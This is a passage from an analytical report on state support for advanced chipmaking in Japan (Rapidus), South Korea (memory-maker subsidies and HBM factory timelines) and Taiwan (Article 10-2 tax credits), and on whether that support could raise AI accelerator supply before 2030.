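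No yield or defect figure is public. METI's experts have judged that the research is on schedule, and Rapidus has to reach a target for defect density (flaws per square centimetre of wafer) in fiscal 2026. METI keeps the details confidential to protect the company's competitive position. Rapidus's chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, said in April 2026 that it was on track to reach its yield targets.

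According to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *2奈米技術傳卡關 Rapidus量產恐延後 日本降低對台依賴遇阻*, Bloomberg reported in November that Rapidus had still not made working SRAM cells, which it had needed to do by the summer to stay on schedule. The company was at least several months behind and still struggling with dust and particles in the cleanroom, according to the report. Rapidus said it still aimed to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, and declined to discuss technical details.

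SRAM is the fast memory inside a processor. Each cell normally has six transistors that must match closely, and an advanced chip contains hundreds of millions of cells. A factory can therefore make good individual transistors and still be unable to make a processor. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, considers making working memory cells much harder than making transistors. Shilov's report relies on unnamed sources, but Rapidus did not announce a working cell, which would have been an easy way to answer it.

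Even with working SRAM, defects would be a bigger problem for AI accelerators than for most other chips. A common simplified model is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the defect density. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 61% of 1-square-centimetre dies would work, but only 2% of 8-square-centimetre dies, which is about the size of the largest accelerator dies. With 0.1 defects the figures are 90% and 45%. A new process could therefore produce sellable chips for cars long before it could produce large AI dies at a reasonable cost.

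On 3 December 2026 Rapidus split its launch into two phases. It still plans to produce some chips by March 2028, but will not produce others until the year ending March 2029 or later, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. A spokesperson said progress in AI had led potential customers to ask for more demanding specifications. The Nikkei newspaper, cited in UDN's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年*, attributed the change to technical difficulties. Customers should get the standard design kit, for chips in cars and robots, as early as the start of 2027, and the high-performance kit, for AI chips, around 2028.

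Both explanations can be true, since higher specifications are harder to meet on a process that isn't working well yet. Either way, the order has reversed from METI's plan, which was for Rapidus to win custom AI data-centre chips first and move on to cars and robots later.

### Planned capacity and packaging

Rapidus told METI that it would start with 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 roughly a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*. The starting capacity is the same as that of the first phase of TSMC's 3-nanometre factory in Kumamoto. The plan predates the December delay, and Nikkei now expects only small volumes in fiscal 2027, so Rapidus is unlikely to reach 25,000 wafers a month before 2029.

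Rapidus would need about 4 trillion yen to reach 25,000 wafers a month, or roughly $1 million for each wafer of monthly capacity. That is nearly twice the estimate for TSMC's new 2-nanometre factories in Tainan. Most of the difference comes from research costs, which TSMC can spread over many more factories.

Rapidus is also building a packaging line in a neighbouring Seiko Epson plant. It plans to make interposers on square panels 600 millimetres across, which have five times the area of a wafer, and to combine several small dies (chiplets) in one package. METI's goals for the project include a test for picking out good dies before assembly. With such a test, in the example with 0.5 defects per square centimetre, cutting the 8-square-centimetre die into four would raise the usable share from 2% to 37%, because a defect would spoil only a quarter of the silicon. The fiscal 2026 work also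 includes designs for connecting 2-nanometre chips to memory, which an accelerator needs. A packaging line in Hokkaido would spare Rapidus's customers from competing for TSMC's CoWoS capacity.

TrendForce (2025) reported that Rapidus hoped to break ground on a second factory in fiscal 2027 and make 1.4-nanometre chips there in 2029, while TSMC was aiming to make its own in the second half of 2028.

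### Which customers want accelerators?

By April 2026 Rapidus was talking to more than 60 companies and had given about ten of them rough price estimates, according to METI. In July James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, found no customer that had committed to buying in volume. Koike had said in April 2025 that he would have a firm customer list by the end of that year. Several names have come up since then, and some of them do design AI accelerators:

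| Company | Reported connection | Accelerator? |
|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu | Plans a 1.4-nanometre AI chip for servers, to be made by Rapidus | Yes, but not on the 2-nanometre process |
| Fujitsu and IBM Japan | NEDO is giving about 76 billion yen for AI chip development; Rapidus is the expected manufacturer | Probably |
| Tenstorrent, a chip designer | Partnership; Koike named it a leading prospect | Yes |
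| Preferred Networks, an AI company, and Sakura Internet, a cloud provider | Basic agreement | Probably |
| IBM | Koike named it a leading prospect | Not specified |
| Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Apple | Koike said in 2025 that talks were under way | Not specified |

Fujitsu's 1.4-nanometre chip, reported by TrendForce, is the most specific of these projects, but it depends on a process that Rapidus does not expect to run in volume until about 2029. The Fujitsu and IBM Japan project appears in Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026). Here the state is paying to design chips that could fill a factory it has also paid for, so an order from Fujitsu would be weaker evidence of commercial demand than one from Tenstorrent. Fujitsu is also a Rapidus shareholder.

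Rapidus expected to make its first customer-designed test chips in late 2026. In October it announced that 17 companies, including the design-software firm Synopsys, would help customers design chips for its process. Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak Capital, saw this as progress but said the biggest question was still "who will actually fill the fab" (Khaleej Times, *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers*, 2026).

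### Can a newcomer take TSMC's overflow?

Supporters of Rapidus point to a shortage of chipmaking capacity. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said TSMC will keep most of the market, but many customers can't get capacity there because their orders are small or low on its priority list. Rapidus estimated in 2025 that the world's supply of 2-nanometre chips would fall 10–30% short of demand in 2030. METI says other sources report gaps of a similar size, though TSMC has raised its spending since the Rapidus forecast. Samsung and Intel are also competing for the customers TSMC can't serve. Samsung began making 2-nanometre chips in 2025, and Intel has joined Terafab, a plan by Elon Musk's companies for a huge chip factory in Texas.

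A second supplier would also protect customers if a conflict over Taiwan stopped production there. But a customer would have to pay for a second design to suit Rapidus's process. One executive told Reuters that their company could not move everything to Rapidus, because if it went wrong "we couldn't go back to TSMC". Small chip designers without production slots at TSMC have less to lose, so they are more likely to be the first customers.

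For the largest AI companies, late delivery is an even bigger risk than a high price. Industry analysts cited in the newspaper World Journal in December 2026 said that the main accelerator families now change almost every year, and that a missed launch costs far more than a cheaper wafer saves. They expect the flagship accelerators of 2027 and 2028 to stay with TSMC, which would be making 1.4-nanometre chips by the time Rapidus was ready for AI customers. Koike says short production times will let Rapidus catch up, and he aims to narrow the gap in later generations, but so far they have not kept the company's own schedule from slipping.

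Critics also point to Samsung, which has decades of manufacturing experience but attracted few customers to its 3-nanometre generation, where it introduced gate-all-around transistors. Kazuyoshi Saito, an analyst at IwaiCosmo Securities, said that running a factory around the clock with stable yields was extremely difficult and that "even Samsung" had struggled. Rapidus is developing one process for a few customers with IBM's help, which makes its task smaller but doesn't show that it can succeed.

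The benefit to Japanese suppliers is more plausible. Minamikawa expects equipment and materials makers to gain from having a leading-edge factory nearby, and by February 2026, 51 chip-related companies had decided to open offices or other sites around Chitose. Suppliers could gain somewhat even if Rapidus never made a competitive accelerator, but this would affect the supply of AI chips only if it helped them sell better equipment to TSMC, Samsung and the memory makers.

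### Making accelerators in volume before 2030

The schedule is tight. If the high-performance design kit arrives in early 2028 and a customer takes a year to finish a design, production of the first test wafers would start in early 2029. The customer would then need several months to test the chips and correct mistakes, so volume production would begin in late 2029 at best. A customer could save time by starting from a preliminary kit, but might have to redo the work when the design rules changed.

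Rapidus would also have to get its SRAM working within months, then cut defects far enough to make large dies or good chiplets. At least one customer would have to place a large order with a factory that had no record of volume production, and find the HBM for the chips. Banks would have to lend most of the money for expansion at about the same time. These conditions depend on one another, because banks want to see orders and customers want to see a factory that can fill them. State equity and guarantees can get the loans started, but they can't speed up the work on yield. Small numbers of accelerators for a customer such as Tenstorrent are possible before 2030, but large numbers are unlikely.

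Even if Rapidus produces chips successfully, it would add less to the world's supply than its own output, because it would use EUV machines that other chipmakers could have bought. Rapidus plans to install ten, about half of them for 2-nanometre chips, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by Notebookcheck. Ten is perhaps a fifth of the number ASML makes in a year. While the machines are scarce, TSMC or a memory maker would probably get more good chips out of them than Rapidus, which is still learning its process. In that case Rapidus would reduce world output during its first years, unless its early orders had led ASML to build more machines.

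## South Korea's chip support and its memory makers

SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM, the memory that ran short in late 2025. A new DRAM line at either company can therefore raise the number of AI accelerators quite directly, as long as Nvidia approves the memory and TSMC has enough logic and packaging to go with it. South Korea's government supports both companies mainly through a tax credit, which is probably worth 14–20% of what they invest at home. It also offers low-interest loans, but these are worth only a small fraction of the sums it announces. Both companies have enough money, but in 2026 they were short of finished cleanrooms, and the factories they plan for the 2030s will need more electricity and water than the sites can yet supply.

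In early December 2026 a trillion won was worth about $750 million, up from about $650 million in June, so press reports from different months may give different dollar figures for the same amount of won.

### The tax credit

Chipmakers can deduct part of their spending on new equipment from their corporate tax. In March 2023 the National Assembly raised this credit from 8% to 15% for large and mid-sized companies, in amendments usually called the K-Chips Act. In February 2025 it raised the rate again, to 20%, with 30% for small companies. If Samsung buys a machine for 300 billion won, its tax bill now falls by 60 billion won, compared with 24 billion at the 8% rate. A separate credit covers research.

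The credit is easy to overlook because the announced packages don't include it, but it costs the state more as the companies invest more. A 20% credit on 100 trillion won of equipment would cost 20 trillion won.

A minimum tax limits how much a large company can deduct in one year, although the company can carry the rest forward. In 2023, when memory makers were losing money and cutting investment, the higher credit rate gave them little cash. By 2026 they had plenty of tax to offset. The government expected corporate tax receipts to more than double to 216.7 trillion won in 2027, largely because of chip profits, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea proposes record $761b 2027 budget to supercharge AI investment*.

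### Loans in the 2024 and 2025 packages

In May 2024 the government announced a 26 trillion won package for the chip industry. Low-interest loans from the state-owned Korea Development Bank made up 17 trillion of it. The rest was mostly for infrastructure, research and training, with 1.1 trillion for a fund for suppliers and chip designers. In April 2025 the government raised the total to 33 trillion won, including 20 trillion in loans. It also promised to pay 70% of the companies' share of the cost of burying power lines to the factories at Yongin and Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul.

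Samsung and SK Hynix can borrow from ordinary banks at low interest rates, so the 17 trillion won in state loans saves them little. If the state charged 3% on a five-year loan when a bank would charge 4%, the loans would have a grant equivalent of about 0.76 trillion won. With the loans counted at that value, the 26 trillion won package is worth less than 10 trillion.

### The National Growth Fund

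President Lee Jae Myung's government launched a much larger fund in December 2025. The National Growth Fund (some English reports call it the Public Growth Fund) was to supply 150 trillion won over five years, half from state-guaranteed bonds and half from private investors, according to Hankyung's *초저리 대출에 쏠린 50조…‘선구안’ 잃은 정책 펀드는 성공할 수 없다*. Chips were to get about 20.9 trillion won, or 14%, with 4.2 trillion planned for 2026. Only AI was to get more, at 30 trillion won. In July 2026 the financial regulator announced it would raise the five-year total to 200 trillion won, according to 경향신문's *판 키우는 국민성장펀드, 투자규모 50조 더 늘린다*.

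The government had meant the fund to develop innovative companies. Critics quoted by Hankyung feared that it would become a lending scheme, because 50 trillion won of the original total was for loans at 2–3% interest and big companies that normally avoid borrowing were queuing for them. In March 2026 the government made it easier for the largest companies to borrow. It can now waive the limit of 10 trillion won in loans and guarantees per company for "mega projects" (류, 2026, *150조 국민성장펀드, D램 등 '메가 프로젝트' 한도 빗장 풀었다*). DRAM made at 16 nanometres or below is among the top-priority technologies.

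By late November 2026 the fund had approved 28.3 trillion won across all industries, which borrowers draw later (도, 2026, *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인*). Some of it supports AI hardware indirectly. For example, Doosan got 530 billion won to expand production of a material used in chip substrates. The fund also approved a loan for Techwing, which makes machines that test HBM and had applied for 50 billion won (헤럴드경제, *National Growth Fund approves W1.35tr in low-interest loans*).

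### What a cheap loan is worth to Samsung

The fund's loan to Samsung was much larger. Samsung is building a factory at Pyeongtaek, called P5, to make HBM and other chips. The factory will cost more than 60 trillion won in total, including 8.8 trillion for the first phase. Samsung is paying 6.3 trillion of that first phase, the fund is lending 2 trillion at about the interest rate on government bonds, and five banks are lending 0.5 trillion at between 3 and 4 per cent, according to 김, in *국민성장펀드, 삼성전자 평택5공장에 2.5조 초저리 대출*. Both loans run for five years.

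The banks lent at 3–4%, so the fund's rate was probably no more than about one percentage point lower. A gap of half a point to a full point would make the 2 trillion won loan equivalent to a grant of about 45–90 billion won, or 0.5–1% of the first phase.

김 reports that Samsung, helped by this finance, will bring the factory's start forward from around 2030 to 2028. The loan seems unlikely to have caused this, since it saved only 1% and Samsung was already paying for most of the work. Customers were competing for every HBM stack, so two extra years of sales would have been worth far more to Samsung than the loan. If the loan did cause the two-year acceleration, it would be among the best-value chip subsidies anywhere.

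### The Special Act and the 2027 budget

Parliament passed the Semiconductor Special Act early in 2026, and it took effect on 11 August. Its decree lets the national and local governments pay 50–100% of the cost of building and running infrastructure for designated chip clusters, according to iNews24's *대통령 직속 반도체특위 신설* (2026). They can pay the full cost of facilities that provide backup, improve safety or secure supplies. The act also sets up a committee under the president and a special budget account for chips. The government will give priority to regions outside the Seoul area when it chooses clusters.

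The decree permits the spending, but parliament has to budget for it each year. For 2027 the government proposed 21.3 trillion won for three "megaprojects" in chips, robots and AI data centres, almost double the 2026 figure (The Korea Times' *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (2026)). The special chip account was to get 2.6 trillion won of government money. Another ministry planned to spend 1.9 trillion won on power and water for four new factories in the southwest, some of which may come out of the chip account's 2.6 trillion (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea sets $15.6 billion budget for chips and AI initiatives in 2027*). On 2 December the National Assembly passed a total budget of 825 trillion won, 4.1 trillion more than the government had proposed (Korea Pro's *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026)).

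In August the government also promised a 5 trillion won fund for chip designers and makers of materials and equipment, and 5 trillion won of trade finance for suppliers (The Straits Times' *South Korea to launch $4.5b chip fund, speed development of semiconductor hubs*). SK Hynix is also using central and local government money to build Trinity Fab, an 874.6 billion won test centre inside its new factory. The centre will have about 50 production machines, and from May 2027 small suppliers will be able to test their products there under conditions close to those of a real production line. This could speed up the development of memory tools, but the centre won't make HBM.

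### Company plans presented as national programmes

The largest Korean figures are for money that companies say they will spend, some of it over decades:

| Announced sum (trillion won) | What it covers | Who pays | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | SK Hynix's plans at three sites | SK Hynix | Coming decades |
| 800 | Four memory factories in the southwest | Companies | Into the 2030s |
| 622 | Chip clusters in southern Gyeonggi, around Seoul | Mostly Samsung and SK Hynix | To 2047 |
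| 81 | A packaging hub in the central Chungcheong region | Mostly companies | Not given |
| 21.3 | Three megaprojects in chips, robots and data centres | The state (proposed budget) | 2027 |
| 2.6 | Special chip account, which may be part of the 21.3 | The state (proposed budget) | 2027 |

The company figures overlap, so adding up the table would count much of the same money twice. SK Hynix's long-term plan for Yongin alone is now put at more than 600 trillion won, nearly as much as the 622 trillion the government had announced for the whole of southern Gyeonggi. The company also plans to spend 100 trillion won on flash memory and packaging in the city of Cheongju (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix puts US$64 billion into Cheongju chip buildout*). Subtracting both from its 1,100 trillion leaves about 400 trillion, which would be half of the 800 trillion for the southwest.

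### The state's share of investment

The two companies spent roughly 75 trillion won on chip plants in 2025, some of it abroad, and have been raising their spending since. The estimate below assumes that they invest 100 trillion won a year in South Korea, and it spreads the 17 trillion won of loans over three years. In the low case, 70% of the investment goes on equipment that qualifies for the tax credit, interest on the loans is half a percentage point below a bank's rate, and none of the budget money benefits the two companies. In the high case, all of the investment qualifies, the interest rate is a full point below a bank's, and all of the budget money benefits them.

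| Support | Low (trillion won a year) | High (trillion won a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit on equipment | 14.0 | 20.0 |
| Loans from the 2024 package | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| National Growth Fund, 2026 chip share | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2027 budget for chips, power and water | 0 | 4.5 |
| Total | 14.2 | 25.0 |

State support is therefore equivalent to a grant of about 14–25% of the two companies' investment. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, because much of the 2027 money will go to suppliers or to sites that won't have factories for years. If the companies invested 150 trillion won instead, the tax credit would still cover the same share of their investment, but the other support would cover a smaller one.

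South Korea gives chipmakers less support for each factory than Japan, which pays about 38% of the cost of TSMC's 3-nanometre factory and a third of Micron's investments. But South Korea's credit applies to everything its chipmakers build, and on these assumptions it costs the state $10–15 billion a year. That is more than the roughly $8.6 billion Japan has approved in total for TSMC and Micron lines that could supply AI chips. Much of the Korean money goes to factories that Samsung and SK Hynix would have built without it.

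### Which factories could add HBM before 2030?

Any new Korean HBM before 2030 will almost certainly come from sites that the companies already occupy.

| Factory | Product | Investment (trillion won) | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | DRAM for HBM | Not given | Already producing |
| SK Hynix Y1, Yongin | DRAM, including for HBM | 31 for the building and cleanrooms | First cleanroom February 2027, first output in the last quarter of 2027 |
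| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | HBM and other DRAM | More than 60 | Full operation in 2028 |
| SK Hynix M17, Cheongju | Flash memory | 19.1 | First cleanroom December 2028 |
| SK Hynix Y2, Yongin | DRAM, reportedly including for HBM | 35.2 | First cleanroom June 2029 |
| Samsung, first factory at Yongin | Contract chips or memory | Not given | Construction from about 2028 |
| Four factories in the southwest | Memory | 800 | Site cleared in the second half of 2028 |

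Most of these dates come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *P5, M17, Y2*. Y1 is the furthest along of the large new projects. SK Hynix moved the opening of Y1's first cleanroom forward by three months, and the building was about 89% complete by November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Inside SK hynix’s $655 million chip test bed*. The company will install machines in six cleanrooms as customers' demand grows, and it expects to finish the factory by 2030. About 20,000 people work on the site each day, according to 조's *31조원 투입한 용인 첫 팹 윤곽*. If Y2 takes as long as Y1 to go from first cleanroom to first chips, it will start production in early 2030.

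Neither company publishes its HBM capacity in wafers, and both can move DRAM wafers between HBM and ordinary memory. The national target is to double DRAM capacity in five years, which is about 15% growth a year (The Business Times' *South Korea unveils ambitious tech plan* (2026)). HBM output could grow faster if it took a larger share of the wafers. If DRAM capacity doubled and HBM's share rose from 20% to 40% (both shares are invented), the number of wafers used for HBM would quadruple in five years, growing about 32% a year. Denser memory would raise output further, but supply might still fall behind demand, because the number of AI chips has grown about 60% a year since 2024 and newer chips carry more memory. SK Hynix warned in June that even its faster building plans would not meet projected demand (Wang's *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (2026)).

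Samsung's Yongin dates are hard to reconcile. The state-owned Korea Land & Housing Corporation (LH) aims to have the site ready for Samsung to start building its first factory by 2028. Industry sources said in July that Samsung wanted to open the factory in 2029 (The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (2026)). Since a factory normally takes two to three years to build, output in 2030 or 2031 seems more likely, unless LH hands over the first plot well before 2028.

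The southwest cluster will take longer still. The government wants to build it on a military air base in Gwangju, which the air force is due to leave in the second half of 2028. Production would begin between late 2031 and late 2033 if preparing the ground takes one to two years, as it should at Yongin, and building the first factory takes another two to three. It would help that the airfield is already flat, whereas at Yongin LH has to blast away hills and remove 50 million tonnes of earth.

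South Korea also plans to add chip packaging lines, mainly in the Chungcheong region, where Samsung and SK Hynix already have plants. Memory makers need these lines to stack and test HBM. TSMC's CoWoS lines do a later step, so the new Korean lines would not relieve a CoWoS shortage unless the companies also offered that step.

### Power and water

The Yongin clusters will need more than 10 gigawatts of extra electricity and 1.1 million tonnes of water a day, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The four southwestern factories would need another 6.3 gigawatts, about as much as four or five nuclear reactors produce. The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, cited the limited power and water around Seoul as a reason to build in the southwest.

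The government plans to supply Yongin with 14.7 gigawatts of power by 2041, partly from new gas-fired plants and partly from other regions. It is also considering a loan from the National Growth Fund for a power plant to serve the cluster. For the southwest, it plans to secure 650,000 tonnes of water a day by 2030 from nearby dams and recycled wastewater. The 2027 budget proposal set aside 1.55 trillion won for power and 386 billion won for water there.

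Moving the electricity may be harder than generating it. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that slow permits and residents' opposition to new transmission lines and pylons have already delayed infrastructure. Burying lines reduces the opposition but costs more, so the state has agreed to share the cost. SK Hynix's site has avoided some of these problems because crews have already bored about six kilometres of tunnel for its power cables. The site's infrastructure was 95.5% complete by November 2026.

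The government is also adding to the demand for power. It plans 8.4 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035, according to Prokerala's *S. Korea to build semiconductor cluster with $517.9 billion in corporate investment* (2026). The data centres would compete for grid connections with the factories that supply their memory.

### Land and permits

LH says it has finished or nearly finished compensation procedures for 99% of the private land subject to them on Samsung's Yongin site, but only 43% of the landowners have accepted its offers. The others have applied for more money through the expropriation process, according to The Korea Times' *Yongin national chip cluster construction begins this month amid compensation, fast-track risks*. Some of the hills belong to family clans whose ancestors are buried there, and archaeologists still had to survey most of the 27 possible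 heritage sites.

The state approved the plan for the site in 21 months, compared with an average of about four and a half years for such complexes, according to The Korea Times. It also began paying compensation earlier than usual and is running several steps at once. LH now aims to complete the whole complex in 2040, seven years earlier than planned.

These measures cost little compared with the tax credit and could add more output, because a factory can't open before it has a site. But they mostly affect the 2030s. Kim said the government would bring forward the construction of new factories by up to 12 years, from the mid-to-late 2040s to the mid-2030s. That would be a major change for the Korean chip industry, but it wouldn't increase the supply of AI chips before 2030. The new law also gives priority to regions outside the Seoul area, while Y1 and P5, the factories that will add the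 most HBM in the near term, are in Gyeonggi, which is part of that area.

### Working hours

Korean law generally limits the working week to 52 hours. Chipmakers wanted the Special Act to exempt research staff, but the published outline of the decree contains no exemption. In October 2026 the ruling Democratic Party introduced a bill for the southwestern cluster that would let research employees in the top 3% of earners set their hours by agreement with their employers. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, which has more than a million members, condemned the bill. The party then said it would submit another version without the exemption, and it set no deadline for a decision (The Korea Times' *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions*).

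The proposed exemption covers developers of new products and technologies, so it would not increase the number of wafers a finished factory could process. It might help a company finish a new generation of HBM and pass Nvidia's tests sooner, which matters for Samsung if SK Hynix keeps most of the orders.

### Are Korean companies left to fend for themselves?

Korea JoongAng Daily complains that South Korea's chipmakers are "largely left to fend for themselves" compared with their Chinese rivals. China's national chip fund has raised 686.7 billion yuan (more than 130 trillion won) in three rounds since 2014, and it shares investment risk instead of making loans. The Chinese memory maker CXMT lost 21 billion yuan in 2023–25 but spent 185 billion yuan, about twice its revenue, on research and new plants. By 2025 it was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker.

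The complaint is mostly right about who pays for the factories. Samsung and SK Hynix pay for most of the 622 trillion won Gyeonggi plan, and the government's direct spending is tiny by comparison. But the paper also counts tax credits as government support, and at current rates they cover a substantial part of the companies' costs.

In May 2026, large technology companies were also offering to invest in dedicated production lines at SK Hynix and to buy EUV machines for it, according to *SK Hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources. One proposal concerned the first phase of a factory at Yongin. SK Hynix was cautious because it had plenty of cash, and accepting could tie it to particular buyers and force it to sell them memory at lower prices.

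This suggests that more money would not have bought much extra output in 2026, though SK Hynix might still accept a grant, which would come with fewer conditions. One of the sources said that available capacity was "essentially zero", and the company could not build a cleanroom any sooner with a customer's money than with its own. It has since sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term contracts. In October, it said that buyers had effectively taken all the DRAM and HBM it could make until 2029, counting orders still under negotiation.

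Korean chipmakers may end up lending to their customers. Hsiao (2026), in *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand*, describes industry discussion of financial support for AI companies. This support would protect future memory orders but expose Samsung and SK Hynix to their customers' investment risks. If AI spending then fell, the chipmakers could lose both the orders and the money they had provided.

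The case for more state finance is stronger in a downturn. Park Gun-su, vice chairman of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association, argues that a chipmaker that stops investing in a slump will fall behind in the next boom, so it needs loans and tax support that last through the bad years. The memory makers' cuts in 2023, which contributed to the shortage of 2026, support his argument. A tax credit helps least in a slump, but a loan can help a lot. If a slump raised SK Hynix's borrowing rate to 6% while the Growth Fund still charged 3%, a five-year loan of 2 trillion won would be worth about 250 billion won to the company, roughly three to six times as much as Samsung gained from a loan of the same size. The fund is due to run until 2030.

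## Taiwan's tax credits and industrial policy for chips

Taiwan's government helped create TSMC, and probably no other chip subsidy has changed world output as much. In 1973 the government set up the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a public laboratory. ITRI licensed chipmaking technology from the American electronics firm RCA in 1976, sent engineers to the United States to learn it, and built a pilot factory in Taiwan. ITRI's head, Morris Chang, founded TSMC in 1987, and a government fund bought about 48% of the shares. The Dutch company Philips bought another 27.5% and supplied technology, and ITRI provided staff and a working plant.

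The state's money mattered because TSMC had few other sources of funding in 1987. Large American chipmakers had declined to invest, and nobody had yet shown that a company could survive by making only chips that other firms designed. Someone else would probably have started a foundry eventually, and people remember successful state investments better than failed ones. Still, the case that state support led to investment that would not have happened otherwise is much stronger for 1987 than for 2026, when TSMC held more than $100 billion in cash and securities. Taiwan now supports the company mainly through a tax credit, though its land and power policies probably matter more to output.

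### Who qualifies for the Article 10-2 credit

Article 10-2 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation, often called Taiwan's chips act, took effect on 1 January 2023. It offers two credits against corporate income tax, one for research and one for equipment. The rates and caps in the table come from the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025). The spending thresholds come from the implementing rules, which the accounting firm KPMG summarises in its *e-Tax alert* (2023).

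| | Research | Equipment for advanced processes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending in the year | NT$6 billion, and at least 6% of revenue | NT$10 billion, on top of the research minimum |
| Credit | 25% of spending | 5% of spending |
| Cap for each credit | 30% of the year's tax | 30% of the year's tax |
| Cap for all credits together | 50% of the year's tax | 50% of the year's tax |
| Location | Research in Taiwan | Machines installed in Taiwan |

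A company must also show that it holds a key position in an international supply chain, using evidence such as its market share. It must not have seriously breached environmental, labour or food safety law in the past three years. The official list of eligible research fields includes logic processes, DRAM and advanced packaging, along with unrelated technologies such as electric cars. Work that only improves an existing product doesn't count.

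The company applies after it has spent the money, between February and May of the following year, and the ministry answers by December. If the company sells or moves the machines abroad within three years, it has to repay the credit with interest.

The last condition is that the company must still pay at least 12% of its income in tax after credits for 2023 and 15% from 2024, though the government could keep the lower rate for 2024. Taiwan's ordinary corporate tax rate is 20%, so under the 15% minimum a company can normally use credits worth no more than 5% of its income. That is a quarter of its tax, less than either cap in the table.

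A company with a taxable profit of NT$1,000 billion that spent NT$200 billion on research and NT$600 billion on equipment would owe NT$200 billion in tax before credits. Its research credit would be worth NT$50 billion and its equipment credit NT$30 billion, both within the caps. Claiming both would cut its tax rate to 12%, which met the minimum in 2023. Under the 15% minimum, it could use only NT$50 billion of credits, which the research credit alone would supply, so buying another machine would not increase the credit it could use. A company whose profits are growing faster than its spending has more room to use the equipment credit, and TSMC may have been in that position in 2026.

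The credit lasts until 31 December 2029 under Article 72 of the statute. Some press accounts give the wrong date, including 盧 (2026), *護國神山還需要「錦上添花」嗎？*, a magazine article that says it expires in 2027. The article also reports that the government removed the ceiling on earlier credits, but it removed only the limit on eligible spending and kept the caps on the share of tax that credits can offset. The ordinary equipment credit covers at most NT$2 billion of purchases a year, so it is worth at most about NT$100 million, whereas Article 10-2 has no such limit on spending.

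### Could TSMC grow too fast to qualify?

Four companies applied for the tax credit in the first year and five in each of the next two, according to UDN's *台版晶片法第3年…今年5業者遞件申請 「這家公司」可望享租稅優惠* (2026). The ministry withholds their names. TSMC has confirmed that its accounts include the credit, but not how much it received.

The research threshold could become a problem for TSMC because its sales are growing so quickly. It spent $7.92 billion on research in 2025, a record, but only 6.5% of revenue. In July 2026 the company forecast that sales would grow more than 40% that year. If they grew exactly 40%, TSMC would have to raise its research spending by about 29%, to $10.2 billion, to stay at 6%. (The test uses the parent company's own accounts, so the exact figure would differ a little.)

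If TSMC missed the 6% threshold, it would lose the equipment credit, and its research credit would fall from 25% to the ordinary 15%, a difference of about $1 billion on $10 billion of research. A company slightly below the threshold therefore has a strong reason to spend a little more on research, while one comfortably above it has only the weaker incentive of the 25% credit itself. Neither incentive gives TSMC much reason to build a factory sooner.

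### NT$53 billion for four companies

In 2026 the Finance Ministry disclosed the cost of Article 10-2 for the first time. Four companies received about NT$53 billion ($1.7 billion) in tax credits in one year, nearly double the Ministry of Economic Affairs' forecast. The figure is probably for 2023, since four companies also applied in the first year.

TSMC reported a net profit of about NT$838 billion and capital spending of about NT$950 billion for 2023. Even if it had received the whole NT$53 billion, the credit would have equalled 6% of either sum. The same amount would cover 3% of the $56 billion that TSMC planned to invest in 2026, and the company earned NT$53 billion in about a week in the third quarter.

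The extra cost to the state may be smaller than NT$53 billion, because a company claiming the new research credit gives up the ordinary one. If the whole sum were research credit, the companies could otherwise have claimed up to NT$32 billion at the 15% rate, and the law would have added as little as NT$21 billion. But tax records for 2023 show that all investment credits together rose by NT$62.5 billion, or 160%, UDN reports. That is more than Article 10-2 cost, so either other credits grew as well or the ministry counted them differently. Makers of electronic components, the category that includes chips, received 80.5% of the total, and their average tax rate fell to 14.59%.

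Another official series looks lower, with credits approved under the whole statute totaling NT$21.4 billion in 2023, NT$29.7 billion in 2024 and NT$49.2 billion in 2025, according to UDN. It counts credits in the year officials approved the claim, often long after the company spent the money, and seems to cover mainly research. The two series shouldn't be added together.

The equipment credit is also low by international standards. On a machine costing NT$10 billion, a company would save NT$0.5 billion in Taiwan and NT$2 billion in South Korea. In the United States, the 35% credit for projects begun by the end of 2026 would save it NT$3.5 billion.

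### Research programmes, the 2027 budget and loans

Direct spending goes mostly to research and training. The government plans to invest NT$300 billion through 2033 in a ten-year chip programme, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan steps up chip R&D, homegrown design software* (2026). That averages NT$30 billion a year, while TSMC spent about NT$250 billion on research in 2025.

The funding includes two projects that run from 2024 to 2028. One pays for equipment at seven university chip institutes, a line for testing processes below 1 nanometre, and a pilot line at ITRI for start-ups and small firms. The other develops chip-design software, including tools for advanced packaging, an area the big software companies do not yet cover well. The projects train engineers and might help packaging in the 2030s, but neither makes accelerators in volume.

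The proposed technology budget for 2027 is NT$182.3 billion, about 9.5% more than in 2026. It covers every field of technology, and the largest increase is for publicly controlled AI computing, according to Chuang (2026) in *Taiwan unveils four semiconductor pillars for Smart Nation 2.0 plan*. Like Japan's funding for AI models, this increase buys accelerators but does not add capacity to make them.

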